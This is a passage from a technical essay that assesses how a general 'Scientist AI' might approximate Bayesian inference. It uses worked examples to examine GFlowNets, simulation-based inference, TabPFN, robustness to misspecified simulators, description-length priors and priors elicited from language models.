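The study doesn't establish whether the model's answers had the right proportions. The noise experiment is less damaging than it sounds, because when a model trains on its own recent answers, a wrong total mostly adds noise to the updates without pushing them in the wrong direction. A separate artificial test is more worrying. Liu and colleagues built a target with three known peaks in 100 dimensions, and after 500 steps FlowRL's samples were almost uniform and missed the peaks. FlowRL had still beaten GRPO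 on mathematics, so a model can get more problems right and write more varied solutions without sampling from the distribution in the formula. Liu and colleagues say that their result describes the endpoint they want and does not guarantee that training reaches it.

### Explanations that training never visits

In the two-protein example, if training only ever includes the graph with no arrows and "A to B", the network can satisfy the balance condition for those two graphs by stopping with probability 1/4 and adding the arrow with probability 3/4. The penalty is then zero, even though "A to B" has a probability of 0.75 when it should have 0.43, and "B to A" has a probability of zero. Dividing score by probability gives 4 for both graphs used in training, so the network behaves as if all the scores summed to 4. The real total is 7, which nobody could discover without scoring "B to A".

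DAG-GFlowNet avoids the problem by making some moves at random. In a graph with twenty possible arrows, it soon tries them all. In text, a random move almost always produces nonsense, so the sampler depends on what the original language model tends to write. Zhu and colleagues generate eight answers to a question at a time. If the original model uses a line of reasoning once in a thousand attempts and training returns to the question ten times, that reasoning has only about an 8% chance of appearing in any of those 80 answers.

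The main reply is that GFlowNets can learn from examples from anywhere. Zhu and colleagues prove that when a GFlowNet trains on its own samples, the balance penalty pushes it in the same average direction as a common variational objective. A GFlowNet trained only that way should be about as likely as a variational method to miss a good explanation. Its advantage comes from outside examples. Hu and colleagues started training on the arithmetic task with 50 worked solutions, and the plan to give the Scientist AI every theory scientists have written down extends the same idea. An AI that can invent new proofs might also propose new theories, and it would need to find each one only once, because training could store and reuse it.

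This reply is fairly strong for theories that some person or system can already produce. For other theories, the network would have to guess from similar ones where a good one might be found. Hu and colleagues call exploration an open problem, especially when the hidden steps are complex.

In the 2026 design, the Explainer's omissions can also affect what the Predictor learns. Training corrects the Predictor according to how well the Explainer's statements help explain the data. If the Explainer never proposes a statement, training doesn't directly correct the probability the Predictor gives it, so that probability depends on what the Predictor has learned from related statements. Bengio and colleagues respond that language is built from reusable parts, which should help the Predictor generalise, and that the system should widen its safety margins or decline to answer when its error may be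 large. But declining works only if the system can detect that something is missing, and in the two-protein example the training penalty was zero despite the omission.

### A score that comes from the network in training

DAG-GFlowNet's scores come from a formula that stays the same throughout training. The Scientist AI would have no such formula for most theories, because their likelihoods require a sum over everything they don't mention. In the 2026 design, the Predictor would have to estimate that sum while it is still learning.

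Suppose two theories should both score 3, but the network gives the second a score of 1. A sampler that satisfies the balance condition perfectly will then produce the first theory 75% of the time instead of 50%. If the network learns from the theories it samples, it will also train on the first three times as often as the second, so the mistake may take a long time to correct.

Making the network's probabilities consistent with one another does not solve this. Suppose a network swaps the two likelihoods in the first protein example, so that the data have a probability of 0.2 if A causes B and 0.3 if A and B share a cause. The overall probability of the data is still 0.25, which matches how often such data occur, and every number obeys Bayes' rule. But the posterior for "A causes B" falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the predicted chance that raising A will raise B falls from 0.62 to 0.48.

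Bengio and colleagues would answer that the statement "A causes B" also has to explain other experiments, translations and related claims, and that the swapped version would fail somewhere, which is probably true given enough varied data. Formally, they require the objective to have a single minimum. The balance penalty meets that requirement for small graphs because the scores are fixed outside the network. If the scores come from the network, a network that is consistently wrong can also have a penalty of zero, so the objective needs something else to rule it out. The 2026 paper states the requirement but doesn't give an objective that meets it.

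Some circularity is normal in machine learning and need not prevent training from working. DAG-GFlowNet, for example, uses an older copy of its network to estimate part of the balance condition. Hu and colleagues tried something closer to the Scientist AI's situation in their film-review task. They first trained the sampler with the language model's scores held fixed, then trained the language model on the sampler's reasons. This is one round of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labelled examples and from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50, but fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20. The experiment gives modest encouragement at best, because it ran for only one round and had correct labels to keep the process tied to reality.

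Writing theories as computer code is a better solution. Researchers can run the code many times and count how often it produces data like those observed, which estimates the likelihood without relying on the network. The 2026 design already treats the output of a computation as a verified fact, so these results could go into the training data. This would help least with theories that people can state only in words, such as an explanation of why a government fell.

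On the remaining error, Bengio and colleagues say their accuracy guarantees apply in the limit of enough data and computation. They also rely on averaging over the Explainer's statements. Averaging reduces random error, but if the network underestimates the same theory every time, the average will underestimate it too.

### Scaling up from a known answer

One test could start with the 29,281 graphs on five variables, for which the exact posterior can be computed. Researchers would describe each graph in sentences and train two versions of a language model to sample the descriptions, one using exact scores and the other using scores it estimates itself. Comparing both versions with the exact posterior would show how much accuracy, if any, the model loses by training on its own scores.

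They would then move to eleven variables, which multiplies the number of graphs by about 10^18, though each arrow's probability can still be calculated exactly. Next, they would hide some of the variables in artificial worlds simple enough to compute the full sum over the hidden values. In some of these worlds, the true theory should be one that the original language model almost never writes and that is absent from the starting examples. At each stage, the researchers would repeat the training with larger networks and more computation, and record the balance penalty and the distance from the exact posterior.

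The technique would pass if larger networks kept the distance from the exact posterior small as the number of theories grew, including in the worlds with unfamiliar theories, and if the version that estimated its own scores did nearly as well as the one with exact scores. The most serious failure would be for the balance penalty to fall toward zero while the distance grew, because on real questions researchers could see only the penalty. Comparing the two versions would also help identify the cause of a failure. The likely problem would be theories that training had never visited if both versions failed, and the estimated scores if only the self-scoring version did.

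## Learning inference from simulated data when no simulator covers the domain

A GFlowNet needs a score for every theory it proposes, while the other main form of amortized inference, called simulation-based inference, needs only a program that can generate data. Researchers draw a cause at random from the prior, run the program to generate data from it, and repeat this millions of times. They then train a network to infer the cause from the data. This works very well when the program resembles the world, but nobody has such a program for most questions people might ask a general world model.

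### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose the causes are coins. A coin's bias is its probability of landing heads, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The simulator picks a bias and tosses the coin eleven times. The network receives the first ten results and gives a probability that the eleventh is heads.

When biases are spread evenly, every number of heads from 0 to 10 comes up equally often in ten tosses. Out of 1.1 million simulated coins, about 100,000 will show seven heads, and about 66,700 of those will land heads on the next toss. Training uses the same logarithmic penalty as next-word prediction. If the network outputs 0.7 for these coins, its average penalty is 0.6391. If it outputs 8/12, the average is 0.6365, the lowest possible. Bayes' rule gives the same number, (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), although nobody applied it during training.

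The general argument is short. Let θ be the cause, x the simulated data and q the network's answer. The training loss is:

L(q) = average of −log q(θ | x) over simulated pairs (θ, x)

For any particular x, the average penalty has two parts:

H(p(θ | x)) + KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))

H is the entropy of the true posterior, the uncertainty that remains after seeing x, and the network can't change it. KL is the divergence that ProteinWorld uses, and it is zero only when the network's answer equals the posterior. The exact posterior therefore gives the lowest possible loss. If the network predicts a hidden value such as the next toss instead of the cause, the same argument shows that the posterior predictive gives the lowest loss. Neither case requires calculating a likelihood, which is a big advantage for theories that are easy to simulate but whose likelihoods are hard to calculate.

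But every probability in this argument comes from the simulator. Suppose the biases of real coins follow a bell-shaped curve centered on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After seven heads in ten flips, the right answer is then about 0.52. The network will still output 0.67, and the error won't show up in its training loss.

This particular error shrinks as data accumulate. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the network would estimate 0.70, and the correct estimate would be 0.68.

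### When physics supplies the simulator

Gravitational-wave astronomy suits the method well because general relativity predicts the signal from two merging black holes, given their masses, spins, distance and a few other quantities. Physicists can therefore simulate as many mergers as they like and add realistic detector noise. *Real-time Gravitational-Wave Science with Neural Posterior Estimation* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2021) trained a neural network on such simulations. On eight real events, the network's results were very close to those of standard software, and each analysis took about a minute instead of about a day.

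The agreement shows that the network approximates the posterior well. It doesn't test the physics, because the standard software relies on the same kind of theory. The theory here is among the best confirmed in science, and physicists can also calculate the likelihood, so they can check and correct the network's answers. A general system asked whether a new tax will reduce smoking would have neither advantage.

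The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes a recent design that is closer to what a general model would need. Researchers can train a single network on many combinations of known and unknown quantities, and users can then choose which quantities to supply and which to ask about. The inference machine in the 2025 Scientist AI design is supposed to do the same for statements, but it would need something to simulate them.

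### A simulator for tables

TabPFN is the most ambitious attempt so far to make one simulator serve many subjects. It is a prior-data fitted network, which means that its developers trained it on artificial datasets drawn from a prior so that it can make predictions on new datasets without further training. A user supplies a table in which some rows have a known outcome, such as whether a patient developed sepsis, and others don't. In a single pass, the network gives probabilities for the missing outcomes. *TabClustPFN* (2026) gives the quantity it approximates:

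p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

D is the set of rows with known outcomes, x is a new row and y is its outcome. Each π is one process that might have generated the table. The integral is the same weighted average as in the protein example, but over a vast range of explanations instead of two.

The processes are random causal models. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes how the company generates them. A program chooses the number of rows and columns and draws a random causal graph. It fills in the variables that have no causes, then works through the graph in causal order, calculating each variable from its causes with randomly chosen functions and added noise. Finally, it picks one variable as the outcome and others as the visible columns. Prior Labs trained TabPFN-3 on more than 8 trillion tokens of these tables and no real tables.

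TabPFN, a network trained on simulated tables, can outperform systems that spend hours fitting models to the real table. The first version could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The September version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), can handle a million rows and 6,000 columns. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets, it is 130 Elo points ahead of the strongest setting of AutoGluon, an automated system that tunes and combines many models. That gap means it wins about 68% of comparisons, and it takes a fifth of the time. A variant that uses extra computation on each table ranks first among 89 methods.

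### A broad simulator or a shared format

Forecasting provides the best evidence that the simulator is broad. Prior Labs fine-tuned TabPFN-3 on artificial time series, and the fine-tuned model came second in average skill on a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, although most of its competitors had trained on real series. TabPFN-3.5 then beat that specialised version without fine-tuning on time series.

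*Beyond IID* (2026), by researchers from Prior Labs and several universities, compared three networks of this type, including an earlier TabPFN, with eight conventional methods on 142 real datasets. In some tests, the new rows came from a group, such as a hospital, that was missing from the known rows. The pretrained networks did best on small tables and on tables whose rows were divided randomly, but they lost to conventional methods on grouped or very large tables.

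Prior Labs responded by changing the simulator to also produce tables whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods, both for new groups and for predicting later periods. With larger tables included, tuned conventional neural networks still led on both. The company also doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes each cell, so the new artificial tables may be only partly responsible for the results. Still, the simulator became broader because people noticed a missing structure and added it by hand.

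TabPFN's simulator covers a wide range of relationships between columns, but information about sepsis or hospitals comes only from the real rows. With a thousand patients in the table, the network mostly has to work out which kind of pattern they follow, and a poor prior does little harm, as with the thousand tosses. A general model would often have no such rows, because nobody can give it a thousand past outcomes comparable to a particular election or a newly proposed law. Its answer would therefore depend much more on the prior.

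Success on many tables also depends heavily on their shared format. Every table has a fixed list of variables, one case per row and a marked column to predict. A question in ordinary language has none of these, so success on many tables does not amount to success in many subjects.

Zhang and colleagues' collection of programs written by a language model is a closer analogue for everyday questions, but it can be only as broad as that model's suggestions.

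### Simulating outcomes that nobody can observe

Simulators are especially attractive for causal effects because they can run the same case with and without a drug, while nobody can observe both outcomes in a real patient. In *Do-PFN* (2025), Robertson, Reuter and colleagues trained a network on tables from random causal models and the results of interventions in those models. The network estimated effects accurately in artificial case studies without being given the causal graph. This is encouraging, but artificial case studies can't show how well the simulator matches real cases.

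*CausalPFN*, another 2025 extension, trains its network only on simulated worlds in which the table records every shared cause of the treatment and the outcome. This assumption would fail in the coffee diary, so the network would wrongly attribute the headaches to the coffee.

Adding hidden causes to the simulator helps, but someone has to decide how common they are. Suppose a hidden cause like sleep explains the diary in 10% of the simulated worlds that match it, and coffee causes the headaches in the rest. The network would then predict headaches on about 20% of days without coffee, instead of the 31% it would predict if the two explanations were equally common in those worlds.

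In 2026, Prior Labs used TabPFN-3 to estimate treatment effects by methods such as predicting the outcome with and without the treatment and taking the difference. It did better than TabPFN-2.5 on a benchmark that uses data from real experiments, but slightly worse on RealCause, another causal benchmark, so better prediction didn't reliably bring better causal estimates. The network does seem to pick up some causal information. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder that could extract causal graphs from the internal activity of an earlier version, mainly from its middle layers.

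### When real data fall outside the simulator

A wrong simulator can do more lasting damage than a wrong prior. Suppose a laboratory simulates a scale whose readings scatter around the true weight by about 1 gram, but the real scale also reads 2 grams too heavy. If a hundred readings of a 50-gram object average 52 grams, a network trained well on the simulations will report 52 grams with a standard error of 0.1. More readings will shrink the standard error without correcting the 2-gram error.

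These readings look normal because a 52-gram object on the simulated scale would produce the same ones. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) calls this situation particularly important because a check for unfamiliar data can miss it.

Data unlike the training simulations cause a different problem. Suppose a simulator produces only coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6, and a real coin lands heads 95 times in 100. The simulator would produce a result that extreme less than once in a thousand trillion attempts. Bayes' rule would still give a probability of about 0.59 for heads on the next toss, close to the highest value the simulator allows. A network trained on these simulations has had no training on anything similar, so it could answer almost anything. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026)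 likewise says that, with enough data, slower methods that use the likelihood settle on the closest fit the wrong model allows, which at least has a clear meaning, while a network trained on bad simulations may predict badly.

*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites experiments in which even a moderate mismatch affected accuracy and calibration, and it groups the proposed repairs into three classes. One changes how the network summarises the data, for example by using the median instead of the average. If one in twenty readings of a 50-gram object is wrongly recorded as zero, the average falls to 47.5 but the median stays close to 50. Another class replaces the likelihood with a measure of fit that is less sensitive to such errors.

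The remaining class adds a model of the simulator's own errors. In the scale example, the laboratory could allow for an unknown offset of typically 2 grams in either direction. The answer would become 52 grams, give or take 2, which reflects the actual uncertainty much better. Even a million readings would not narrow that range further. To narrow it, the laboratory would have to put an object of known weight on the scale.

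These repairs help in experiments. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly and Frazier, 2026) trains a robust network mainly on simulations that resemble the observed data. On two artificial problems and one real one, this method was more accurate and better calibrated than standard methods, and its predictions fitted the data better.

*Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) tests inference on 100 real radio measurements with a simulator that the researchers knew to be wrong. Refining the network's answer with a slower sampling method, which compares simulated data with the real measurements, markedly improved the predictions. The refined predictions also fitted better than those of a method designed to be robust. The researchers suggest that the network that summarises the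 data works better on unfamiliar measurements than the one that turns summaries into probabilities.

A better fit doesn't guarantee the right cause, though. The faulty scale's readings fit a weight of 52 grams perfectly. The repair in *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) provides a valid range for the setting that brings the simulator closest to reality. For the scale, that setting is 52 grams, which is useful for predicting the next reading but misleading about the object's weight. The paper also offers a test of whether the simulator fits at all, but the scale example would pass it.

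*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) concludes that no method fully fixes a simulator with the wrong structure. Its example is a coastal flood simulator calibrated on past storms, which may underrepresent extreme winds. Many repairs also need the observed data during training, so the network has to be retrained for each new dataset. That is acceptable for one expensive experiment, but a general model can't retrain for every question. Doing extra computation when a question arrives, as in the radio test, is more practical.

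### Training on a learned world model

The 2025 Scientist AI plan proposes learning a simulator where none exists. The world model would generate pieces of causal theories, including the variables, their values and the causal links between them. The inference machine would then train on questions about these samples. This would extend simulation-based inference to any subject the world model covers, but the inference machine would also train on the world model's mistakes.

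In the protein example, if the world model gives "A causes B" a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the inference machine will learn that raising A raises B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.83, when the right answer is 0.62. A larger network with more training will get closer to 0.83. Bengio and colleagues write that computation, not data, is the only limit on scaling this step. That is true of making the inference machine match the world model, but making the world model match the world still takes real data.

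They also expect simulated data to help most in rare, high-risk situations, as it does in research on self-driving cars. Simulated data is useful there because ordinary datasets contain few such cases, but that also leaves few real records to check the simulated ones against. The risk grows if the inference machine estimates the likelihoods that the world model uses to weigh its theories, because bad simulations could then lead it to undervalue the evidence that would correct them.

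The 2026 design mostly drops this plan because it has no separate world model to generate training data. It still uses sampling in smaller roles. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling pieces of causal graphs to generate training statements about interventions, so that the Predictor learns how changing a variable differs from observing it.

They also describe an optional way to divide the training objective:

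J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits the Predictor's beliefs about the past, including causal mechanisms, to the data. The second trains its predictions about the future to follow from those beliefs. The stop-gradient operator, sg, holds the beliefs about the past fixed in the second term. This is a safety measure meant to keep training from selecting beliefs for their effects on the future. It also brings back part of the 2025 plan, because the beliefs about the past now serve as the simulator, and any mistake in them passes into the forecasts. The first term still corrects those beliefs against real records, which is an improvement on training only on simulated samples.

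The 2026 design also requires every future variable to share its causal mechanism with some past variable. This is reasonable for the laws of physics. But even if a storm stronger than any on record has the same mechanism as past storms, the data may still contain little information about how that mechanism behaves at that strength.

### Testing a learned simulator

Researchers could test the 2025 plan in an artificial world whose rules they know. They would have a system learn a world model from a limited set of records, then train an inference network on samples from that model. They would compare this network with one of the same size trained directly on the same records, and with another trained on samples from the true simulator. The world should contain traps like the faulty scale, and a few records from an accurate scale that expose the fault.

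The plan would succeed if the network trained on the learned simulator beat the one trained directly on the records, approached the performance of the one trained on the true simulator as records accumulated, and gave less confident answers where the world model was wrong. It would fail if more computation kept reducing the loss on simulated questions while the error on real questions stopped falling. The researchers would have to score the answers against the true world, because calibration tests that use the learned simulator would share its mistakes.

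Researchers could also test whether a network trained on a broad simulator can handle structures the simulator lacks. They would remove one structure at a time from TabPFN's simulator, such as groups, changes over time or hidden causes, then retrain the network and test it on real tables where that structure matters. If the network still predicted well, a general simulator could be useful even if it were incomplete. If it predicted well only when the simulator included each structure, the designers of a general model would have to anticipate what every subject needs, as specialists do now.

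## What replaces a prior written by a specialist

A specialist who builds a narrow model allows for the peculiarities of the subject mainly by choosing the prior. In the protein example, raising the prior for "A causes B" from 0.5 to 0.8 raised the answer from 0.62 to 0.80 with the same data. Nobody can do this by hand for every statement in every subject. A general system could instead apply one rule that favours short theories, which is LawZero's plan, or it could ask a language model what to expect. (TabPFN's developers wrote a broad prior in the form of a simulator, but it covers only tables.)

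### A prior over formulas

The Bayesian machine scientist is a program that looks for a formula to explain a set of measurements. It samples formulas roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Its prior comes from 4,080 mathematical expressions that its developers collected from Wikipedia's list of scientific equations named after people. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, give it as:

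p(m) = exp[−Σ (αₒnₒ + βₒnₒ²)]

Here m is a formula and nₒ is the number of times it uses operation o, such as multiplication or sine. The developers fitted α and β so that formulas drawn from the prior use each operation about as often as those in the collection do, with similar variation from formula to formula. For example, if β is 0 and α is 1.5 for multiplication and 4 for sine, a formula with two multiplications gets a weight of about 0.050, and one with a multiplication and a sine gets about 0.004. The data would have to be about 12 times as likely under the second formula to make the two equally probable.

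This prior comes from many fields, and a specialist usually knows more about the problem at hand. *Probabilistic Regular Tree Priors for Scientific Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) gives the example of a scientist looking for the law of gravity, who might know that moving both bodies by the same distance can't change the force between them. That rules out every formula that depends on the first body's position x₁ alone and keeps those that depend on the difference x₁ − x₂. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (2023) replaced the machine scientist's prior with one written for adsorption, the sticking of molecules to a surface.

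### What happens when the prior is weaker

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo point out that treating all formulas as equally probable, the obvious way to weaken the prior, favors complicated formulas because they vastly outnumber simple ones. If each extra symbol multiplies the number of possible formulas by ten, an equal prior over formulas of up to ten symbols puts about 90% of the probability on those with exactly ten.

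The machine scientist was compared with PySR, a standard program that evolves formulas and has no explicit prior. In one test the data were a constant, 31, plus random noise. The machine scientist found the constant at every noise level and with 10, 100 or 1,000 data points. PySR always returned something more complicated, even with little noise and plenty of data. When the data came from a straight line, PySR found it at low noise but overfitted badly at high noise.

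PySR and the machine scientist differ in more than the prior, however. PySR picks the formula at the bend in a curve of error against complexity, and a constant formula sits at the end of that curve, so PySR can't choose it. The machine scientist also averages over the adjustable numbers in each formula, which penalises the formula by a factor of about 32 for each such number when there are 1,000 data points. It would therefore keep some of its advantage with a flat prior.

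The approximation that Guimerà and Sales-Pardo use allows a rough calculation of the prior's own contribution. Suppose the prior makes a straight line 1,000 times less probable than a constant, and the truth is a line. With N measurements, the line wins if:

(N/2) × ln(1 + V/s²) > ln 1,000 + ½ ln N

V is the variance of the line's values and s² is the variance of the noise. The left side measures how much better the line fits, and the right side adds the prior's penalty to the penalty for one more adjustable number. With 100 measurements, the line is favored until the standard deviation of the noise is about 2.2 times that of the line's values, and with 1,000 the limit is 6.9 times. Removing the prior's penalty would raise the first limit from 2.2 to 4.6, but it would also remove the penalty from thousands of wrong formulas, some of which fit the noise by luck.

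Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, found the same pattern in simulations. At each noise level they generated 40 datasets of 100 points from a known formula. Below a noise level of about 0.6, the true formula was always the most probable. Above 2 it almost never was, and above 3 most of the sampled formulas were trivial ones such as a constant, which have the highest prior probability. They conclude that beyond a certain noise level no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. Their main examples give the machine scientist an advantage, because they drew the true formulas from its own prior.

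### Half as probable for each extra bit

The general substitute is the length-based prior of the 2025 Scientist AI design, which needs no collection of equations. If L(T) is the length in bits of the shortest description of theory T, the prior is:

P₀(T) ∝ 2^(−L(T))

This prior discourages needless complexity in any subject, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo note that any prior over formulas corresponds to a code in which probable formulas have short descriptions. With the illustrative numbers above, the machine scientist's prior is a description-length prior in a language that uses 2.2 bits for a multiplication and 5.8 for a sine. Choosing the language therefore means choosing the prior. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues called the choice of language an important question and left it open.

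The usual defence is a theorem about general-purpose programming languages. For any two of them, A and B, there is a constant c such that for every theory T:

|L_A(T) − L_B(T)| ≤ c

The proof uses a translator, a program written in language A that runs programs written in language B. Putting the translator in front of a description of T in B gives a description of T in A. The translator's length is the same for every theory. A second translator works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer one.

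A constant difference in description length can decide the answer when there is little data, but it stops mattering with enough data. Suppose the theory that a politician resigned out of envy takes 40 bits to state in a language that has a short word for envy and 60 bits in one that doesn't, while a rival theory takes 40 bits in both. The two theories start with equal odds in the first language, but in the second the odds against the envy theory are 2²⁰ to one, or about a million to one. The envy theory then needs 20 bits of evidence to bring the odds back to even, where one bit is an observation twice as probable under this theory as under its rival.

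A laboratory could easily supply that, since a thousand measurements that each favour a theory by a tenth of a bit add up to 100 bits. The theorem also holds for the resignation, but the resignation may have left only three relevant documents. If each is worth one bit, the evidence favours envy by 8 to 1, and the posterior probability of envy is 0.89 in the first language and about 1 in 131,000 in the second.

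The best reply is that a specialist's prior mostly summarizes earlier evidence, which a general system would have in its dataset. In the gravity example, a prior based only on length slightly favors the wrong kind of formula, because x₁ is shorter than x₁ − x₂. But a system that had also seen data on springs, magnets and collisions could state once that physical laws don't depend on where one starts measuring. If that principle takes 30 bits to state and saves 4 bits in each of a hundred laws, it saves 370 bits overall, and the system would then give more probability to formulas for gravity that follow it. Records of millions of people would justify a short word for envy in the same way. This reply works poorly for ideas that matter in only a few cases, because stating them once saves few bits.

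Designers could also average over languages. With equal weight on the two languages above, the envy theory starts at odds of 1 to 2 and ends at a probability of 0.80. Averaging over two languages lowers a theory's prior probability by at most one bit compared with the language that suits it better, and averaging over a thousand lowers it by at most about ten bits. Someone still has to choose the languages, but a bad choice does much less damage.

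Ordinary language has its own weakness, which is that it can state a complicated theory in a few words. "A demon moves the planets" is shorter in English than Newton's law of gravitation, though a programmer would need a lot of code to specify the demon. The demon theory should still end up less probable, because it doesn't predict where the planets will be. Similar theories about one-off events, such as "a foreign agent arranged it", are harder to rule out because there is so little for them to predict.

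### What can be expressed, found and computed

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe the prior as broad and neutral, and they require it to give every causal model a probability above zero. Their requirement that at least one of these models be correct has an exact meaning. A causal model W is correct if assuming it turns the prior into the true probabilities, P*:

P₀(· | W) = P*(·)

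The argument that the system can express every known scientific model relies on the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a computer program can carry out any calculation that follows a definite procedure.

That is a good argument, but it doesn't show that any of these models is correct in the sense of the formula. Newton's law, for example, is easy to program but slightly wrong about the orbit of Mercury. The requirement also assumes that some program gives exactly the right probabilities for everything in the world. This may well be true, but the thesis is about calculations and doesn't establish that the world works like one.

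*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that in scientific discovery every available model may be wrong. Statisticians call this an M-open problem. A high posterior then shows only that a theory does better than its rivals, so the paper recommends separate checks on whether the theory fits the data at all. A general system would need such checks even if its language could express a correct theory, because it can only compare the theories it has found.

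Finding a theory by brute force quickly becomes impractical as the programs get longer. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ strings of up to 60 bits, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need 73 years to try them all. Each further bit doubles the time. Some of the programs would also run forever, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A specialist's prior focuses the search on a few plausible theories, whereas a length prior only ranks shorter ones first. A learned prior can do better. *Distilling Wikipedia mathematical knowledge into neural network models* (2021) trained a language model on formulas from Wikipedia and used it to guide a search for equations, which then recovered more of the right expressions and produced fewer meaningless ones.

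Even when the system has found a theory, applying it may take too much computation. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, publishes the product, and asks whether the smaller prime ends in 7. The answer follows from arithmetic, so the exact posterior is 0 or 1. A Predictor that can't factor the number should answer about 0.25, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often. Bengio and colleagues accept this gap and don't assume that the Predictor can recognise everything its data imply.

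### Asking a language model for the prior

A language model is trained on what specialists wrote, so it might supply their expectations directly. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) tested this on regression, which predicts an outcome such as a house price by adding up the effects of several features. They told a language model to act as an expert statistician and give a best guess for each effect, with a standard deviation. They then fitted the regression to as few as 20 cases and compared the result with standard priors that center every effect on zero.

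To rule out memorised data, one test used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the training of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had ended. With 20 sales to learn from, the model's prior gave errors 5.8% lower than those from the best standard prior. The advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100, as expected for any prior once there are enough data.

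The results elsewhere were mixed. Zou and Liu chose 18 more datasets by rules they fixed in advance. With 20 cases each, the language model's prior lowered the error by 1.7% to 7.4% on six datasets and made little difference on eight. On the other four, it raised the error by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four were artificial datasets whose descriptions didn't match how the data arose, so a human specialist would probably have gone wrong there too.

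The useful information came from the meaning of the features. When the researchers replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned the same uninformative prior every time. In three problems built from known formulas, such as pressure loss in a pipe, Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave the irrelevant variables an effect of exactly zero. It was much less accurate about the sizes of the real effects.

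It was even worse at estimating its own uncertainty. The ranges it gave should have contained 95% of the true effects, but they contained anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on the dataset. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) likewise found that language models' more confident priors were often worse than their vaguer ones.

Zou and Liu tested two reasonable ways to repair a language model's prior. The first kept the model's best guesses but used the data to set how much to trust them. In a test with deliberately wrong guesses, this cut the harm to about a quarter of what it had been. The second mixed the model's prior with a vague one and adjusted the weight on each according to the evidence, much like averaging over description languages. On the 18 datasets, the mixture was never more than 7.5% worse than the best choice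 available.

Zou and Liu's standard priors are automatic, so their results show whether a language model is better than having no specialist, but not whether it is as good as a specialist. They ran most of the tests on the small Gemini model, and a stronger model could do better, especially on effect sizes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule assumes that the prior doesn't already include the data. Suppose the language model was trained on the biologist's article about proteins A and B. When asked for a prior, it might give "A causes B" the article's posterior, 0.6, instead of the original 0.5. Applying the same data again would raise the probability to 0.69 without any new evidence. The error is larger when the evidence is strong, since data that favour a theory by 20 to 1 would end up favouring it by 400 to 1.

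Earlier studies belong in a prior, but using the same study again as data counts it twice. Zou and Liu could avoid this because their data were new house sales. It is harder to avoid in a general system, because questions often concern things people have already written about.

Asking the model repeatedly creates another version of the problem. Suppose the true size of an effect is 0.2, and a language model answers 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a tolerable error. If it gives the same answer twenty times and the software treats the answers as independent, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.045, and the true value is almost seven standard deviations away. In Zou and Liu's tests, an average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors in different answers had correlations between 0.92 and 0.99, even when the question was reworded or put to another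 company's model.

Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report how a feature relates to the outcome by itself, whereas a regression coefficient measures the feature's effect with the other features held fixed. For example, houses with more bathrooms cost more partly because they are bigger. Rewording the question didn't fix the problem.

Training the Predictor from scratch, as LawZero intends, should prevent double counting, because the prior comes first and each record is then counted once. Fine-tuning an existing language model takes less compute but could count some evidence twice, because that model has already been trained on many of the same articles. Some of its earlier confidence could remain because training stops before it reaches the objective's minimum, which is the same wherever training starts.

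### Dividing up the specialist's work

A description-length prior can replace a specialist's prior for discouraging overfitting in every subject. It can also come to reflect principles like the one about gravity if the system has enough data from related problems to learn them. It gives little help in searching for theories, and when evidence is thin, the system's answers may depend on the description language its designers chose.

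Language models are better suited to the search for theories. They can suggest which variables matter and in which direction, which is a large part of what a specialist contributes at the start of a project. The evidence so far is against trusting them to decide how large an effect is or how certain to be about it. A sensible approach would be to have a language model propose theories, then weigh them using a length prior averaged over several description languages. The Scientist AI divides the work similarly between its Explainer and Predictor.

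Neither priors written by language models nor length priors clearly replace a specialist's judgment of how much to believe before the data arrive. Researchers could test this with experiments that laboratories have planned but not yet run. Specialists and language models would each write priors for the results, and the researchers would add length priors in several languages. They would then reveal the first five results, then the first twenty, then the first hundred, and at each stage score how well each prior predicted the rest. If the language models matched the specialists after five results, including in fields with a small or mistaken literature, a general system could do without hand-written priors. If the length priors still disagreed with one another after twenty results, a specialist would still have to choose the language for questions with that little evidence.

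## Learning causal structure when no list of variables is given

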